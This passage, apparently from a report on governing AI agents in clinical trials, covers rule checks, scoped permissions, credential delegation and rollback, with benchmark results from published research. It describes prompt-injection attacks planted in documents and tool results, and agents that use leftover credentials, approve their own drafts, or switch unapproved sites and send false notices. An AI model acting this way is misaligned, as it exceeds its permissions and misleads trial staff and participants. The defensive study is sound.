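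The checker can also crash. When that happened, Reddy and colleagues let the original call go ahead so that faulty checks would not block good actions. That suits an experiment about task success, but for the diary, the checker should block the call and alert someone, because a late switch at an approved site is much easier to correct than an unapproved switch.

### What the rules prevent and what they cost

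Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. In the robot tests, the agent received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the rules came from detailed descriptions of the same kinds of hazard that the test contained. With rules, the agent also completed slightly fewer of the safe tasks, 54.26% instead of 58.62%. The checks took a few milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, so they added little delay.

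Rules can also help an agent finish its work. Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks for the airline agent and ran 50 tasks five times each. With the checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs of each task showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test and the gain could be close to zero. An agent that cannot make a forbidden change sometimes finds the permitted one, but in one task GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the blocked request and failed every time.

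The rules varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the correct solution to the task contained the blocked call. All 161 blocks by the cancellation check were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by the baggage check were. Across the five checks they examined, 63 of 320 blocks were false, or about one in five, and 40 of those came from the baggage check. A sponsor that looked only at the higher success rate would have kept the baggage check despite its errors.

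Yu and colleagues report a larger effect on rule-breaking. On the same airline test, with a 26-billion-parameter open model, the share of the agent's attempted changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without their rules to 2.6% with them. In a simulated shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the rules, 116 instead of 353, but did not complete fewer tasks. As with AgentSpec, the people who reported these results also built the system.

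In their security tests, set in a simulated bank, planted instructions succeeded in 46.5% of attempts without the rules and in none with them. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the rules, 70.8% compared with 79.2%, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance. One blocked task shows how rules can cause such a loss. To prevent an attacker from substituting another account, a rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the rule blocked the legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

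In a set of workplace messaging tasks, tightening one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. If a rule in a clinical trial blocked that much ordinary work, staff would soon look for a workaround, which would probably have no checks at all.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

The main objection to coded constraints is that they cover only what their authors thought of. The approval rule applies to the diary but not to email, so coordinators at the 12 unapproved sites would still receive the agent's false notice that the daily diary is in use. Some might then tell participants to start daily entries on paper.

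The usual reply is to deny by default. The sponsor lists the actions that the agent may take, and the checker blocks everything else. The diary agent's list might include reading site records and changing the diary at approved sites. Sending email is not on the list, so the checker blocks the notice even though nobody predicted that the agent would write one. This works well against unexpected kinds of action, but it makes the agent somewhat less flexible, and someone has to extend the list whenever the agent needs a new action.

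Denying by default does not help when a permitted action is wrong. The approval rule would let the agent switch on the daily diary at an approved site whose staff are untrained. It would also allow a daily diary that is missing the weekly version's chest pain alert. Further rules could catch both mistakes once somebody has thought of them, but the next mistake may be different.

Some mistakes are hard to express as a rule. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) found that fixed checks caught outputs that were empty, malformed or repeated, but missed answers that looked correct and had no support in the evidence, such as a plausible name that the model had inferred. A second language model, acting as a judge, rejected some of these. In a clinical trial, an agent might similarly write a neat note that a letter covers the amendment when the letter is about something else.

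Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that software can check using the proposed action and the current state of the system. Such rules can check whether a site has an active approval, but not whether a change is urgent enough to go ahead without one. The rule in the pseudocode would block a diary change even if it were meant to remove an immediate hazard, although a sponsor may make such a change before approval. The rule therefore needs an exception that a named person can use but the agent cannot.

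### Who writes, tests and changes the rules

One person is unlikely to write a good rule alone. The study manager knows that approval comes before the switch, a regulatory specialist knows what "in force" means in each country, and an engineer knows which fields and tools exist. Burugupalli and colleagues found a similar split among the experts they interviewed. Technical experts focused more on tool permissions and system design, while clinical and governance experts focused more on whether the controls suited the work and who would be accountable for them. The researchers also found that existing guidance sets no minimum requirements for constraining an agent's autonomy, so each company has to decide how many rules are enough.

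The tester should try the approval rule on more than the 28 approved and 12 unapproved sites. She should add a site whose approval begins tomorrow, one whose committee has withdrawn approval, one with a blank date, and one with a letter for the wrong protocol version. She should also try to change the diary by every other route, including the import function and the integration software.

Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass inspection and still halt the work when combined. For example, one rule might block the daily diary until staff have recorded their training, while another blocks the training record until staff have practised on the site's daily diary. Each rule is sensible, but together they would prevent any approved site from switching to the daily diary.

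Replaying rules over old logs is an easy way to test whether they block too much. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over recordings of an agent that worked without them, and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. On a telephone company's tasks, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade requests while a bill was overdue. A sponsor could replay its rules over the changes that staff made for earlier amendments, if someone has confirmed that those changes were correct.

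The agent should also be unable to change the rules that restrain it. Khosravi and Huo fix the requirements and store a digital fingerprint of them before the agent runs its first check, so that nobody can loosen them after seeing an inconvenient result. A change to the diary rule should go through the same approval and testing as a change to the trial's software, using an account that the agent cannot access. These controls should apply to people too, because they are most tempted to relax a rule when it is holding up 12 sites.

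Writing dozens of rules by hand is slow, but a language model can draft them from a written policy in minutes. When Yu and colleagues tried this, automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the drafts for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One draft blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools needed to log in. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look anything up. A much stronger model made some of the same errors, including a rule that would have blocked every call. Ordinary software could find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools.

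A rule that runs but means the wrong thing is harder for software to detect. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from examples, and the rules caught 87.26% of risky code. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases stopped, but they also report a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it is unclear how many hazards got through.

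In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) go further by having a model write the check while the agent is working. A guard model reads the policy and the agent's latest request and output, plans what to check, and writes a short program that other software runs. They tested this on 316 requests for hospital records, where doctors, nurses and administrators are allowed to see different data, and on 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence". The guard was right in over 98% of the hospital cases and over 83% of the web cases, and did better than a model that judged the requests without writing code.

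Those rates still allow up to six wrong decisions on the hospital requests and up to 34 on the web tasks. The finished code runs the same way every time, but a model writes new code for each case and can misread the policy each time, which brings back part of the problem that coded constraints are supposed to remove. A model could reasonably draft a rule as short and important as the one on ethics approval, but the study team should read, test and fix the draft before the agent starts work.

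## Scoped permissions: limiting what the agent can reach

The approval rule runs when the agent tries to change a site's diary. A scoped permission takes effect earlier, because it limits the agent's access to named actions, records, studies, environments and time periods. If the agent's account cannot change live diaries, the diary system rejects the request whether or not the site has approval.

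Scoped permissions follow the security principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. A permission determines whether the agent can reach a tool or record, while a constraint determines whether a particular use is acceptable at that moment. For example, an account might have permission to change diaries throughout one trial, but a constraint could still block the change at site 31 because approval is not in force there.

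Permissions are simpler than constraints and less vulnerable to bad data, since a mistyped approval date has no effect on an account that cannot publish. But they go out of date. If the sponsor limits an agent to the 28 approved sites on Monday and one ethics committee suspends its approval on Wednesday, the agent can still reach that site until somebody edits the agent's account. A constraint that checks the approval record before each change will block the site as soon as staff record the suspension.

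### The dimensions of scope

"Access to the diary system" could mean almost anything, so a sponsor has to settle at least seven points.

| Dimension | Broad access | Access that fits the diary task |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, change, publish and delete | Read, and write drafts |
| Record type | Everything in the connected systems | The protocol, approval records and diary drafts |
| Study | All the sponsor's trials | This trial |
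| Site | Drafts for all 40 sites | Drafts for the 28 sites on the study team's list |
| Blinding | Blinded and unblinded data | Blinded data only |
| Environment | Test and live systems | The test copy |
| Duration | Until somebody removes it | Until the end of the working day |

One broad setting can undo several narrow ones. An account restricted to a single trial and 28 sites can still do serious harm if it can publish there. The test copy is safe to write to only if it has no route to participants, so that needs checking too. If an engineer made the copy from live data and left the real phone numbers in, a test reminder could reach a patient.

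### Permissions for the example amendment

Before the agent starts, a data manager copies the weekly diary into the test system. The agent can then draft the daily version without reading the live settings.

| Resource | Read | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended protocol | Yes | No | It contains the new diary schedule |
| Approval letters and dates | Yes | No | Each draft must cite them, and the agent must not fill in blanks |
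| Draft diary configuration | Yes | Yes, for 28 sites | This is the agent's task |
| Live diary settings | No | No | A person publishes the change |
| Treatment allocation | No | No | The amendment does not affect treatment |
| Electronic signatures | No | No | A signature has to represent a person's decision |
| Email to sites | No | No | The study manager announces the change |
| User accounts and permissions | No | No | The agent could widen its own access |

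Suppose the agent again takes "implement the amendment" to mean all 40 sites. The test system accepts 28 drafts and rejects the other 12. No participant gets a new prompt, because the agent cannot publish. Coordinators receive no false notice, and the CTMS doesn't show the amendment as finished. Instructions hidden in a scanned letter could still spoil the drafts, but they couldn't make the agent publish them or email a treatment list to an attacker.

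Several failures are still possible. If somebody misread the letter for site 31 and put the site on the list, the agent will draft a change for it. The agent may also leave the chest pain alert out of the daily diary. All 28 drafts will then lack the alert but look reassuringly consistent, and a hurried manager may publish them. Read access is also a risk if the agent can send text outside the company, even through a web search tool, because a search query can contain a paragraph of a confidential protocol.

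The restrictions also take up staff time. At five minutes a site, checking and publishing 28 drafts takes two hours and 20 minutes, which is manageable for one amendment but adds up for a sponsor running dozens of trials.

### Whose account the agent uses

The permission table has no effect if the agent logs in as the study manager, because it then has all her rights, including publishing and signing. Fisher (2026) discusses this kind of borrowed login in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a Japanese trade article on the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, sharing a user's credentials makes it hard to establish who performed an action, which becomes a legal and privacy problem when the action involves medical information. An agent that runs on someone's own computer can also inherit that person's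 rights. NIST describes many of these problems as decades old.

If the agent has its own account, its rights can be narrower than the manager's, and its actions appear under its own name. The sponsor can also disable that account without locking the manager out.

An account needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, to prove its identity. Long-lived keys are convenient, but @IT reports that they can end up in plain text in settings files and logs, where anyone who finds one may be able to use it. A short-lived token limits the damage because a thief could use it for perhaps 30 minutes, rather than up to a year for a one-year key. Some systems also tie the token to the program that requested it, so a copy is harder to use elsewhere. Short-lived tokens do little to limit the agent's own mistakes, however, since the agent in the example amendment changed 40 sites in minutes.

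Often an agent acts on behalf of a particular person. A system can handle this delegation as follows:

1. The study manager signs in and gives the agent a task.
2. An identity service issues a token that names both of them, the permitted actions and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the token with each request.
4. The diary system checks that both the manager and the agent may take the action, and logs both names.

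The agent should be able to take only the actions that both it and its user are permitted to take. The study manager may publish diaries, but her agent cannot, because publishing is not one of the agent's permitted actions.

Checking an agent's permissions but not those of the user it acts for creates a weakness called the confused deputy, in which a privileged program acts for someone who lacks the privilege. Suppose a site coordinator isn't allowed to reopen a diary entry after its deadline, but an AI support agent is. She asks the agent to reopen Tuesday's entry for one participant. If the diary system checks only the agent's account, it accepts the request, and the participant can rewrite Tuesday's symptoms on Friday. The coordinator may have meant well and may not have known she was bypassing a control.

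### When one agent prepares and approves

Separation of duties means that one person prepares a change and another approves it. Software usually enforces this by requiring two different accounts. If an agent drafts the diary under its own account and can also work through the manager's open session, it can approve its own draft, and the approval will pass the software's check because the two steps are recorded under different names.

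Using a second agent as the approver may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. As an invented example, suppose the drafting agent has a 1% chance of misreading which sites are ready, and an independent reviewer misses one such error in ten. The chance that the error gets through is then 0.1%. If the reviewer is a second agent that always repeats the first one's misreading, the chance stays at 1%. Giving the approver a separate account does not guarantee the independent judgement that reduces the risk.

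The person who gave the instruction is also a weaker approver than a colleague would be. If the study manager wrongly believes that site 31 is ready and puts it on the list, the agent's draft will match her belief and she will probably approve it. It is safer to bar all agents from approving live changes and have someone who did not write the instruction approve them.

### NIST's work on agent identity

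NIST is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. In the February draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One is OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens, which is already the Model Context Protocol's main way of authorising agents. They also asked for answers to problems that the standards leave open, such as how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorised it.

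The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from what it decides to try. Preventing a confused deputy requires several of these principles together, including least privilege, delegation and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

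NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, and NIST has not yet published the planned practice guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) The February paper lists office work, security and software development as possible uses, so a trial sponsor has sound principles but no tested design for a trial management system.

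One of the paper's open questions is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. A sponsor can easily list the permissions for a diary change. This would be much harder for an agent that investigates why enrolment has slowed, because the agent's findings determine which records it needs next.

### Progent: permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that writes a new set of permissions for each task. The permissions are rules that allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and inputs. A rule might allow the email tool only for messages to one address. Ordinary software checks every call and blocks anything that no rule allows.

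A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Since a planted instruction could fool that model too, Progent compares each proposal with the existing policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic solver checks each policy update by searching for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If it finds one, the update widens the agent's access and needs approval. Otherwise, the update goes through automatically. For the diary, cutting the permitted drafts from 40 sites to 28 would go through automatically, but adding the right to publish would need approval.

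Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and ASB covers ten other scenarios.

| Test and agent | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

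GPT-4o reportedly completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and other models showed little or no drop in task completion. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools without checking their inputs, blocked fewer attacks and reduced task completion more. All these models are now old, and the lower attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B suggest that a current agent might benefit less in absolute terms.

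The results in the table come from runs in which every request for wider access was approved, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, which a busy study team may not have. Only 6% of updates needed approval. The tests left out two attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because attacks that use only permitted actions are outside Progent's stated scope.

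*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a hostile tool result could lead the update step to loosen those policies. Requiring approval for wider access prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses the bad requests.

The first point matters more for the example amendment, which involves no attacker. Progent's model would receive the same ambiguous instruction as the agent, "implement the amendment," and could easily write a policy that allows changes at all 40 sites. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that is too broad. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, which take priority over the model's policy. A sponsor could enter the permission table as fixed rules and let the model narrow access further.

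### Mozi: permissions by role

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler method to drug discovery, the search for promising molecules that comes long before a clinical trial. A supervising agent divides the work among specialised agents, and ordinary code limits each one to the tools listed for its role. For example, an agent that searches the literature cannot start a computationally intensive simulation of how molecules bind to a protein. The system enforces these limits in production (Strict Mode) but makes all the tools available for debugging (Permissive Mode).

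Mozi scored better overall than an existing biomedical agent, Biomni, on a set of 88 drug-discovery tasks, though both got many of them wrong. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification questions right and Biomni got 20. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and Biomni got 23. The test compared whole systems, so it does not show how much the role permissions contributed, and Cao and colleagues say that the scores reflect the model's knowledge as well as the quality of its tools and coordination. They also report that their computation agent has great difficulty choosing among a very large number of tools, so a shorter list might make an agent more accurate as well as safer.

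Role permissions would keep a document-filing agent away from the diary, but they would not limit a diary agent to 28 sites. A role that includes the "change diary" tool allows changes at every site unless something also checks the tool's inputs. Having two modes is also risky. A sponsor that tests in a permissive mode learns little about how the agent performs under its real restrictions, and one that forgets to switch modes before release releases the agent without restrictions.

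### Why access tends to grow

A sponsor may write a precise permission table and find that the vendor's software cannot enforce it, perhaps because it offers only two roles, reader and study administrator. The sponsor could then put a small program between the agent and the software. The program would hold the administrator's credential and give the agent a single tool, "save a draft for a listed site". Progent can run as such an intermediary, though Shi and colleagues warn that it cannot control tools built into the agent that bypass it. In the long term, it would be better for vendors to support finer permissions. Booth and colleagues list one standard that could help, Next Generation Access Control, which bases access on attributes of the user and the record.

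Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In a blinded trial, one file may link participants to kit numbers and another may link kit numbers to treatments. Different people can safely hold one file each, but an agent that reads both can work out what every participant is taking. A sponsor that reviews permissions one at a time will miss this problem. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user has a right to see the result.

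The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. There are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among n permissions, so an agent with 10 has 45 pairs and an agent with 20 has 190. Agents tend to accumulate permissions because each new task adds some and people rarely remove them when the task ends. Biometric Update lists this "privilege creep" among the threats that NIST's principles address. Expiry dates are the simplest remedy, since access then ends unless somebody renews it. A standard called SCIM also lets software create, update and revoke accounts across several systems, so closing an agent's account in the CTMS need not leave another one open in the EDC.

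Deadlines add pressure to widen access. Suppose the diary agent reports on a Friday afternoon that it cannot finish because it lacks permission to publish. An engineer can fix the error in a minute by making the agent an administrator, and the decision will look right because the task then succeeds. Shi and colleagues saw some of this trade-off in their tests. Approving every request for wider access let the agent complete more tasks than a policy that never changed, but attacks succeeded slightly more often than when the system refused every request. An agent may also get around a restriction by itself, for instance by using a credential that somebody left in a settings file. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether an agent tries to expand its privileges or evade restrictions.

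When an agent's request is refused, the permission may be too narrow or the agent may be attempting something it shouldn't, and the error message is the same in both cases. Someone other than the person waiting for the result should find out which it is. If the agent does need more access, that person can grant the one missing permission for a limited time. Burugupalli and colleagues also suggest reconsidering an agent's risk rating if it gains write access. Permission to publish would raise the diary agent's rating from Moderate to High, so the engineer's one-minute fix should trigger a new risk assessment before the agent runs again.

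## Rollback: what can be undone and what cannot

Constraints and permissions reduce the number of wrong changes that take effect, but some will still get through. Rollback returns a system to an earlier correct state while keeping the record of what happened. In the example amendment, rolling back the diary settings at the 12 unapproved sites takes minutes, but prompts that have already been answered cannot be undone.

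### How far an action can be reversed

| Way to reverse it | Example in a trial | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel it before it takes effect | Discard an unpublished draft of the daily diary | A line in the log |
| Restore an earlier version | Switch a live site back to the weekly diary | Whatever happened while the wrong version was live |
| Offset it with a second action | Cancel an order for drug kits | A fee, or kits already on the road |
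| Nothing reverses it | A coordinator reads an email, a patient takes a drug, a doctor learns who is on placebo, a participant fills in a diary | The effect itself |

An action can move down this table as time passes. Suppose that at 9 a.m. the agent switches site 31, one of the 12, to the daily diary, and the phones are due to send the first prompt at 6 p.m. If someone restores the weekly version at noon and the phones update before 6 p.m., participants never notice. Someone can still restore the setting at 7 p.m., but ten people have already received a prompt.

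*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles an agent's actions according to how reversible they are. Reversible actions run immediately, and the system undoes them if the task fails. The system holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the whole task is ready to take effect. In the meantime, the agent receives a reply that the message is queued.

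Researchers tested Atomix with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed, timed out or been cancelled. Atomix sent none of them, while a method that relied on offsetting actions afterwards sent 400. Both delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 bad ones. A sponsor that labels "notify sites" as a reversible action would lose much of the protection in the same way.

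### Compensating actions

Engineers call the second action in the table's third row a compensating action. The idea comes from 1987 database research that split long jobs into small steps and paired each step with another that reverses it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to get a car. The agent has to cancel both bookings, or the customer pays for a trip that cannot happen.

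The sequence of a rollback matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent adds a site to the supply plan and then orders kits for it, it should cancel the order before it removes the site. Otherwise the order may point to a site that no longer exists in the system.

Three of the four RAC researchers work at the software company WSO2. Their system logs every tool call. When a step fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest. Ordinary code runs the compensation from the log, so it does not depend on the model to keep track of completed steps. A model may still choose the compensating actions if developers have not specified them.

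In the hardest test, an agent booked flights for three people and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With RAC, the agent left no stray bookings in two of three runs. The same kind of agent without RAC failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. But with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to show which model is better, but they show that multi-step undo was unreliable even in a small simulated task.

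A system can also take far more compensating actions than it needs. In one run without limits on time or cost, a rival system called SagaLLM kept replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary ones. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it, so the original might have behaved better. In a trial, a loop like that would cause further harm, because every cancelled order or withdrawn notice reaches a supplier or a site.

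RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can find no compensating action for it. This is unsafe in a trial, where a tool may have no compensating action because its effects cannot be undone. For example, RAC would treat an email that reveals a participant's treatment as harmless, although sending it is among the most serious things an agent could do.

### Correcting a record without erasing it

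In most software, a good undo leaves no sign of the mistake. A trial record has to keep the wrong value, the correction, the name of whoever made each change, and the reason. Accountants follow a similar custom when they correct a wrong payment with a second entry and leave the first in the books. For site 31, the history of the diary setting might read:

| Time | Change | Made by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
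| Monday, 09:04 | Weekly to daily | Diary agent, for the study manager | "Implement the amendment" |
| Thursday, 10:30 | Daily to weekly | Data manager | The site has no ethics approval for the daily diary |

An inspector can see from these two lines that the site used the wrong diary for three days. If the data manager deleted the first line, the daily entries from those days would have no explanation, and the inspector might suspect the site of inventing them.

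Restoring a backup of the whole database can do much more damage. Suppose the team restores Sunday night's copy on Thursday morning. The 12 sites return to the weekly diary, but the 280 participants at approved sites lose up to 840 valid entries from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Those entries can't be collected again, because a participant asked on Thursday about Monday's pain would be answering from memory. If the audit trail is in the same database, the restore also removes the evidence of what the agent did. The EDC and CTMS still hold this week's data, so they no longer match the diary system.

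A backup is still useful as a reference. The team can open it as a separate copy, read the old settings for the 12 sites, and enter them in the live system as new changes. Restoring everything makes sense mainly when the live data is gone or unusable, as it was after the Replit deletion.

### Recovering the example amendment

Suppose the agent switched all 40 sites on Monday morning, and a coordinator phones on Thursday to say that her site has no approval. By then, the 120 participants at the 12 unapproved sites have received a total of 360 daily prompts and answered 250 of them. The team could recover as follows.

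1. **Stop the agent.** An administrator disables its account and cancels any requests still in the queue. This does not stop the prompts, because the diary system sends them by itself. A data manager therefore has to act on the 12 sites before 6 p.m., without interrupting the diary at the other 28.
2. **Find every affected object.** The team searches the audit trail of each system for the agent's account since Monday. It finds 40 diary settings, the edit checks for 400 participants, one CTMS status and 40 emails. It then looks for consequences recorded under other names, such as the queries that the EDC raised automatically. The agent's own summary is no substitute for this search.
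3. **Restore the 12 configurations.** The data manager switches the diary and its edit checks back together. If she restored only the diary, the EDC would go on asking for seven entries a week and send queries about the missing six. She also checks that the phones have received the change.
4. **Correct the notices.** The study manager emails the 12 coordinators, says plainly that Monday's message was wrong, and phones anyone who does not reply. She corrects the CTMS, which still shows the amendment as finished everywhere.
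5. **Keep and mark the diary entries.** The 250 answers stay in the database with a label saying that participants gave them on an unapproved version. The statisticians decide how to treat them before anyone shows them results by treatment group. Staff close the false queries with a reason and leave them on file.
6. **Assess and report the deviation.** The sponsor records what happened at each site, tells the investigators, and decides whether it has to report a serious breach. This starts as soon as someone recognises the problem, because the deadline does not wait for the repair.

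The third step needs care because Monday's state may no longer be correct. If one of the 12 sites received its approval on Wednesday and has finished its preparations, switching it back would create a new error. Some of the 28 approved sites may also have to return to the weekly diary for a while, because the agent never checked whether their staff had completed the training or whether participants had signed any new consent forms.

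Even if every rollback step succeeds and the expected number of entries returns to 2,080 a week, the 120 participants will still have received unapproved prompts, and the trial will have lost an undisturbed week of their data. Some of them may also trust the trial's next message a little less.

### Making rollback easier or less necessary

Rollback is easiest at the stage shown at the top of the first table, before anything has taken effect. A dry run helps users catch mistakes at that stage by showing what a command would do without carrying it out. Before the diary change, it might show "40 sites, 400 participants", and a study manager who expects 28 sites would probably stop. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that software providers offer such previews so that users can approve an agent's changes before they become final.

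Staging goes further than a preview because the agent does the actual work in a separate copy. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps an agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before releasing anything, which can reveal a problem that no single step shows. For example, an agent might properly read a treatment list and summarise a supply problem, then put the summary in an email to a blinded doctor.

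A system can also replace a permanent action with a reversible one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) moves a file to a backup area when an agent tries to delete it, and refuses actions it cannot undo. A trial system could likewise retire a form instead of deleting it.

Releasing a change to one site first, which engineers call a canary release, is a good way to find faults in what the team has built. If the daily diary lacks the chest pain alert, a careful check of the first site could reveal this before 27 others have the same fault. A canary release is much less likely to reveal the approval error, because a sensible team would test the change at an approved site. The change would work there, and the agent would then switch the other 39 sites, including any without approval.

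Batch limits deal with that error better, provided that someone checks each batch. Suppose the agent takes the 40 sites in random order and has to stop after every two, while a person compares those two with their approval letters. The chance that the first batch contains at least one unapproved site is:

1 − (28/40 × 27/39) ≈ 52%

The check will therefore probably expose the mistake in the first or second batch. With an average of ten participants at each unapproved site, the outcomes are:

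| Release | Unapproved sites switched, on average | Participants affected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 sites at once | 12 | 120 |
| Two at a time, and the check always spots an unapproved site | 1.2 | 12 |
| Two at a time, and the check spots each unapproved site half the time | 2.2 | 22 |
| Two at a time, with no check | 12 | 120 |

With a perfect check, the agent can switch at most two unapproved sites. If the check happens before the evening prompt, the team can switch those two back before any participant notices. Without a check, the limit only delays the same result. The limit also slows the work, since the 28 approved sites need 14 batches. These take almost three weeks at one batch a day, or about two working days at one an hour.

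An automatic stopping condition can replace some of the human checking. In one test, Cordon cancelled a clean-up task because it would have deleted more files than a set limit allowed. For the diary, the sponsor could stop any plan that covers more than 28 sites, the number with approval. The condition has to check the plan before the agent starts, because if it only counts sites as the agent changes them, it won't stop the agent until the 29th, after about eight unapproved sites have been switched.

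The choice of what to measure is just as important. STRATUS repairs failures in cloud computing, and it cancels a repair if the system's condition gets worse. It scores a state s as:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a repair is kept only if μ is no higher afterwards than it was before. By that measure the diary mistake would look like a success, because the software works at all 40 sites and nothing raises an alert. A trial needs its own measure, such as the number of sites running a diary they have not approved. The mistake would raise that number from 0 to 12, so the system would reverse the change.

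Unique request numbers prevent the duplicate schedules that a retry after a timeout can create. The agent attaches a number to each request, for instance "create a daily schedule for site 7, request 5501". If the same number arrives again, the diary system returns the original result. This works only if the agent keeps the same number on every retry. Mohammadi and colleagues use such numbers in Atomix, but have tested the protection only within a single running program.

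It also helps to write the undo plan before the change, so the team knows beforehand how much can't be undone. *POLAR* (2026) criticises several agent systems, including STRATUS, because a person can review their rollback only after it has run. For the amendment, the plan could be half a page listing the settings to restore, who may restore them, and which effects nobody can undo.

### Research on undo for agents

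Rollback gets little attention in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. No published study has tested any of the systems described here in a clinical trial.

GoEX, an early attempt from the University of California, Berkeley, offers two ways to undo an action. In one, a language model writes the reverse action along with the original, and the software can test both in an isolated copy. In the other, the system relies on older tools that keep versions, holding a database change open until the user accepts it or tracking files with the version-control program Git. The second is slower but gives a firmer guarantee, because it doesn't depend on a model to write the correct reverse action. Patil and colleagues describe the design but report no measurements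 of how well it works.

Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected part of the system. If a repair makes things worse, the software restores the saved states one by one, starting with the latest. Each attempt may contain at most 20 commands, and only one agent may make changes at a time. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 13 simulated cloud failures.

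| Version of STRATUS | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one first | 9 of 13 |

Retrying was nearly useless unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. The sample is small, but the gap is large and fits the earlier point that errors build on each other. STRATUS solved nine of a second set of 18 problems, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In eight problems, a quirk of the test made the fault disappear when the agent restarted the failed component.

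The comparison also shows how much cloud repair differs from trial work. STRATUS assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the paper acknowledges is hard to achieve when an action involves outside systems. The same difficulty arises in a trial, where actions can affect participants, who are outside the system.

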